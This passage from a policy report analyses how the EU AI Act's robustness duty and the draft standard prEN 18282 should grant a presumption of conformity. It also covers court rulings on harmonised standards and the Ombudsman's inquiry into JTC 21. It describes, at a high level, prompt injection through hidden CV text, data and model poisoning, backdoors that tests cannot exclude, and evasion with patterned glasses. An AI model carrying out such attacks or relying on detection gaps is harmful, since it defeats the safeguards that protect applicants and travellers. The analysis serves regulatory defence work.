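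A procedure can also improve the weakest companies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the Commission's 2021 impact assessment on why the law should regulate accuracy and robustness when companies already want products that work: "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". The same reasoning applies to attacks, because a company that has never listed its possible attackers will probably learn something by doing so.

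Two companies can follow the same procedure and reach very different results. In the earlier example, one company tolerated a success rate of 25 per cent for hidden instructions, while its competitor tolerated only 0.125 per cent. Both would receive the same presumption, and the lenient company could use it to defend the figure it had chosen for itself.

The European Commission's own criteria also count against this option. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it would assess the AI standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

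A clause that requires a provider to analyse threats fits that last criterion badly. The Commission has cited EN 18286, which deals entirely with how a provider organises itself. That suits Article 17 of the Act, which requires a management system, but Article 15(5) requires a resilient product.

### Stated attackers and measured outcomes

A narrower presumption would cover only the attackers and tests the standard describes. If the ranking program withstood 3,000 independent injections by testers who had a copy of the model, authorities would presume it resists attackers of that kind. The company would have to show separately that it resists other kinds of attackers.

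Researchers already state the limits of many of their results. A certificate from randomised smoothing holds up to a stated distance, and a privacy guarantee holds for a stated ε. Tamponi and colleagues want similar precision for robustness, and consider an instruction like "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague to assess. The Commission could limit the presumption in the same way without changing the law, by insisting that Annex ZA list the attackers and tests behind each entry.

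But Article 15(5) does not divide the duty by attacker, so a provider with a presumption of conformity for six kinds of attacker would still not know whether it could lawfully sell the system. It might also spend its whole budget on those six, and real attackers could read the list and try something else. However, providers already have to make part of their case for compliance themselves, because prEN 18282 leaves out conventional IT security.

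A stricter option is to withhold the presumption until the standard limits what an attack may achieve, for example by allowing at most one hidden instruction in 1,000 to succeed. The checklist is the best support for this option, because assessors can hardly verify a result objectively if each provider sets its own limit. About a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the draft standards in February 2025, and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

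The Commission has also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, is unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. prEN 18282 could face the same objection, because it defines cybersecurity risk by loss or disruption instead of harm to people.

For some attacks, however, nobody can honestly write an outcome criterion. No efficient test can rule out every backdoor in a downloaded model, so a presumption that depended on such a test would never take effect. Without the presumption, providers would have to work from the text of Article 15(5) alone, and every provider of a biometric system listed in Annex III would need a notified body unless common specifications were available.

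The Commission replied that it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if a finished standard failed its assessment.

The Commission could avoid much of this drawback by restricting individual clauses, as it did for radio equipment. It could withhold the presumption where an outcome criterion is feasible but missing, as with hidden instructions in CVs, and accept a well-specified procedure where no such criterion is possible.

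### Sector standards and expiry dates

Tamponi and colleagues would put the detail into domain-specific standards. They point out that protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They warn that general standards will leave too much interpretation to providers, who may apply the rules arbitrarily. On this view, the presumption for a complete system should come from a standard written for its sector.

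The main objection is that these sector standards do not exist, so a presumption that depended on them would cover nothing for years. Some sectors are better placed than others to write them. Medicine, for example, has notified bodies whose experience could help the drafters. A general standard could therefore give a presumption for test methods now, and sector standards could extend it to pass marks later.

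A presumption also becomes harder to justify over time. It is in effect a prediction of how systems that meet the standard will fare against future attacks, and the evidence for that prediction weakens as attackers improve. Tamponi and colleagues likewise criticise static standards for becoming obsolete. This is the argument for letting the presumption lapse unless the Commission renews it.

Manufacturers have a strong reply, because a company may spend years designing a surgical robot and needs to know that a newly published attack won't remove the legal basis for its design. A lapse also wouldn't create a better test. Until JTC 21 wrote one, providers would have no presumption and authorities would have no agreed method.

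A fixed review date would be easier to defend than automatic expiry after every new attack. Certificates from notified bodies already last only four or five years, so companies are used to renewals. The review could be limited to the test clauses, because the advice to record where training data came from will go out of date much more slowly than a list of prompt injections. It is less clear whether current rules would let the Commission cite a standard for a limited period from the start.

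### Four questions for each kind of attack

The same answer need not suit every attack in Article 15(5). Four questions help to decide how far a presumption is justified for each:

- Does the standard address what the law requires?
- Would two assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict?
- Does a pass predict that the system will resist real attacks?
- Is the standard current?

Each failure has a different remedy. Annex ZA can state a gap in coverage, while disagreement between assessors requires a more precise criterion. If passing a test predicts little about resilience to attack, the presumption should cover less. An outdated test needs a review.

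The table is this report's analysis, not an official assessment. Its answers are based on the draft standard's outline and the research on each attack, so the standard's final wording could change some of them.

| Attack | Requirement addressed? | Same verdict? | Does a pass predict resistance? | Current? | What the presumption could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes, though perhaps not for data retrieved during use | Yes for source records and guarantees from voting | Yes up to a stated number of changed items, if the provider uses voting; otherwise only for the backdoors tested | Only if limits count poisoned items, not percentages | Source records, and resistance to a stated amount of poison |
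| Model poisoning | Yes | Yes for signatures and the results of a named scanner | No, because a supplier can plant a backdoor that tests miss | Supplier checks age slowly, scanners quickly | Checks on the supplier and limits on damage, but not the absence of a backdoor |
| Evasion | Partly; the test headings mention neither printed glasses nor prompt injection | Yes for certificates; less so for expert attackers | Only within the certified distance or for comparable attackers | Not for long, especially for prompt injection | Resistance to named inputs, with the attacker's knowledge and effort stated |
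| Confidentiality attacks | Yes, and system prompts too | Yes, if the standard fixes the false-positive rate and the attacker's access | Yes for membership inference with a small ε; otherwise only for the attacks tried | Privacy guarantees last; attack tests do not | A stated limit on identifying people in the training data |
| Model flaws | Only if the drafters say what they test | Yes for listed relations between inputs and outputs | Only for those relations | Until the system's inputs or purpose change | The listed relations |

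The more repeatable a security test is, the less well it often predicts resistance to real attacks. Two assessors who run the same 300 old injections will get nearly the same result, but that result is weak evidence of how the system would withstand new ones. Two specialists given the model's parameters and 200 hours would produce better evidence, but another pair might find a weakness they missed. A standard could fix the specialists' access, working time and minimum experience. Assessors could then agree on whether the company carried out the test properly, and the presumption would cover resistance to that amount of effort.

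Partition and vote gives the most convincing guarantee against data poisoning, but most companies will not use it because it reduces accuracy. They will rely instead on source records and on tests with planted backdoors. The table therefore supports a broad presumption for a few providers and a modest one for the rest. The standard could define these as two levels with separate entries in Annex ZA.

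A test for model flaws needs a definition of the term, but under the Commission's checklist, the drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements. They could list the relations to test without claiming that the list defines the legal term. They would then have to mark the requirement as partly covered in Annex ZA.

Five separate presumptions also do not amount to a presumption for the whole system, because attackers can combine methods. Unless the standard also requires a demanding test of the complete system, Annex ZA should not list the general duty in the first sentence of Article 15(5) as covered, even for AI-specific vulnerabilities.

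### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

Better tests would still leave open who should choose them. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and two judgments explain why some of their standards nevertheless count as part of EU law.

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), case C-613/14 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, began as a contract dispute over crushed stone in Ireland. The Irish Supreme Court asked, among other things, how to establish whether the stone complied with the harmonised standard. The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret the standard. Its task is to interpret EU law, but a private body had written the standard, and the law on construction products described such standards as "non-mandatory texts".

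According to EU Law Radar's summary, the Court held that it could, because the standard forms part of EU law for this purpose. CEN had written it at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and its legal effects depended on the Commission publishing the reference. If the Commission cites prEN 18282, a national court could therefore ask the Court of Justice what the standard means by a technique that is "not reasonably attainable". Judges with no special knowledge of machine learning could then have to interpret any vague wording the drafters leave in place.

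Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment goes. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it narrowly, as concerning only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues more broadly that if standards are part of EU law, the principles of the rule of law must also govern how private bodies write them.

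The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P), arose after the Commission refused two non-profit organisations' request for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the organisations. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance.

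The ruling also matters to the standards bodies' finances, because they sell the texts. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls it a landmark decision. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but maintains that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission has cited it. On that view, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not yet cover the AI security standard, prEN 18282, which readers still have to pay for.

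This timing is a particular problem for security because the people who break a defence are often outside researchers, who would be most useful while the drafters can still change the tests. Tamponi and colleagues observe that copyright restricts access to an existing standard on the robustness of neural networks, so researchers often work with other definitions. Secrecy gives little protection, because an attacker can buy the draft. The standard doesn't need to contain the inputs that a provider uses to test its own system, which are the details worth keeping secret.

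### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted a more balanced membership, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

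BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, has a related concern. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) credits the European system with more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades but considers it ill-equipped for the risks that AI poses to consumers. BEUC wants the groups that represent the public to have real influence on standards as well as a place in the discussions.

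The Commission replied that the work needs people with technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey begun in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members. Small companies, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions each have an EU-funded organisation that follows the work. The organisation for small companies leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness.

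The survey weakens the charge that industry dominates by numbers, but it doesn't show who has the most influence. "Independent" experts may have corporate clients, and the official list of members gives no professional affiliations. An overall majority also doesn't show who sits in Working Group 5, which is writing prEN 18282. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, while the European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not just AI.

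The Commission has limited influence on the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and do not write the text. Five work in the unit that supervises the AI Act. The other two, from the units for cybersecurity and for coordinating standards, are less active.

In their reply, CEN and CENELEC mainly addressed transparency. They pointed to the public enquiry, a website, an online discussion group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said this was more than they usually do. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisations. The rules they cited also provide for a formal vote after the enquiry, but prEN 18282 may skip that vote.

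In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle of standardisation and referred to the code of conduct that participants hear at the start of each meeting. The code forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they pass on information that isn't in the official minutes.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. That statement was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court referred to "detailed monitoring" by the Commission. The Commission then confirmed that it was responsible for this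 monitoring and for checking the finished standards, but not for their technical content.

The Commission rejected using its expert-group rules for JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that sell AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise. This is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest in JTC 21, but they should still be disclosed, since a company's engineer can contribute just as much if everyone knows who the employer is.

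The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) notes that in the toy safety ruling the Court decided on access to finished standards but took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission maintains that these documents are not EU law and that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

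Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that the procedures for writing such important measures should be transparent, and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome as a request to the Commission for more transparency.

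In the decision, the Ombudsman cleared the Commission's conduct but did not judge whether any standard is good enough. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and asked it only to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened in May, so any new openness will come too late for most of the drafting. It could still help with the comments that JTC 21 has set aside for the second version.

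### Where a tolerable attack rate is a decision about rights

Security might seem a safer subject for a private committee than one such as discrimination, because people disagree about what makes a hiring program fair, whereas providers, employers and honest applicants all want hidden instructions to fail. Much of the work is also technical. An engineer can determine whether a digital signature is valid, or how many clean tests support a claimed success rate, without making a political judgment.

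The shared interest weakens once security requires spending money or giving up accuracy. A successful cheat does the employer little harm but can deprive another applicant of an interview, so a committee that thought mainly about the employer could accept a rate of successful cheating that the applicants would not. In her opening letter, Anjinho made a similar point about AI standards in general, which she expected to involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

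At the border, the choice is between different people's rights. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass the cameras each day, and two wanted people a month try to get through in patterned glasses. By accepting looser matches, the provider could cut the attackers' success rate from 20 to 10 per cent, but the system would wrongly flag one innocent traveller in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Over about five months, the border force would catch one more wanted person and stop roughly 13,500 more innocent people.

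Engineers can estimate those numbers, but they cannot use their expertise to decide whether the exchange is acceptable. The same is true of a seemingly technical limit in a privacy test. If a standard let an attacker identify 0.5 per cent of the people in a training set of photographs of 50,000 asylum seekers, the committee would have accepted the exposure of 250 of them.

Some measures also burden particular groups. A filter that compares the visible text of a CV with the text in the file will catch hidden instructions, but it may also flag files that contain invisible descriptions for blind readers. An assessor who looked only at the detection rate would miss this. Drafters can face a similar judgement when they define the attacker model, for instance over whether a government system must withstand attacks by its own staff.

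If the standard leaves such figures out, each provider chooses its own, usually without publishing its reasons. That is no more democratic, because a provider is even less accountable than JTC 21. Common specifications would give the decision to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, but the Commission would have to find a defensible figure for each use.

The standard could instead require the provider to state its limit in terms of the people affected, such as displaced applicants per thousand vacancies or innocent travellers stopped per day. The presumption would cover how the provider tested the system but not the limit it chose. An authority could then accept the test results and argue that the limit was too high, without first rebutting the presumption.
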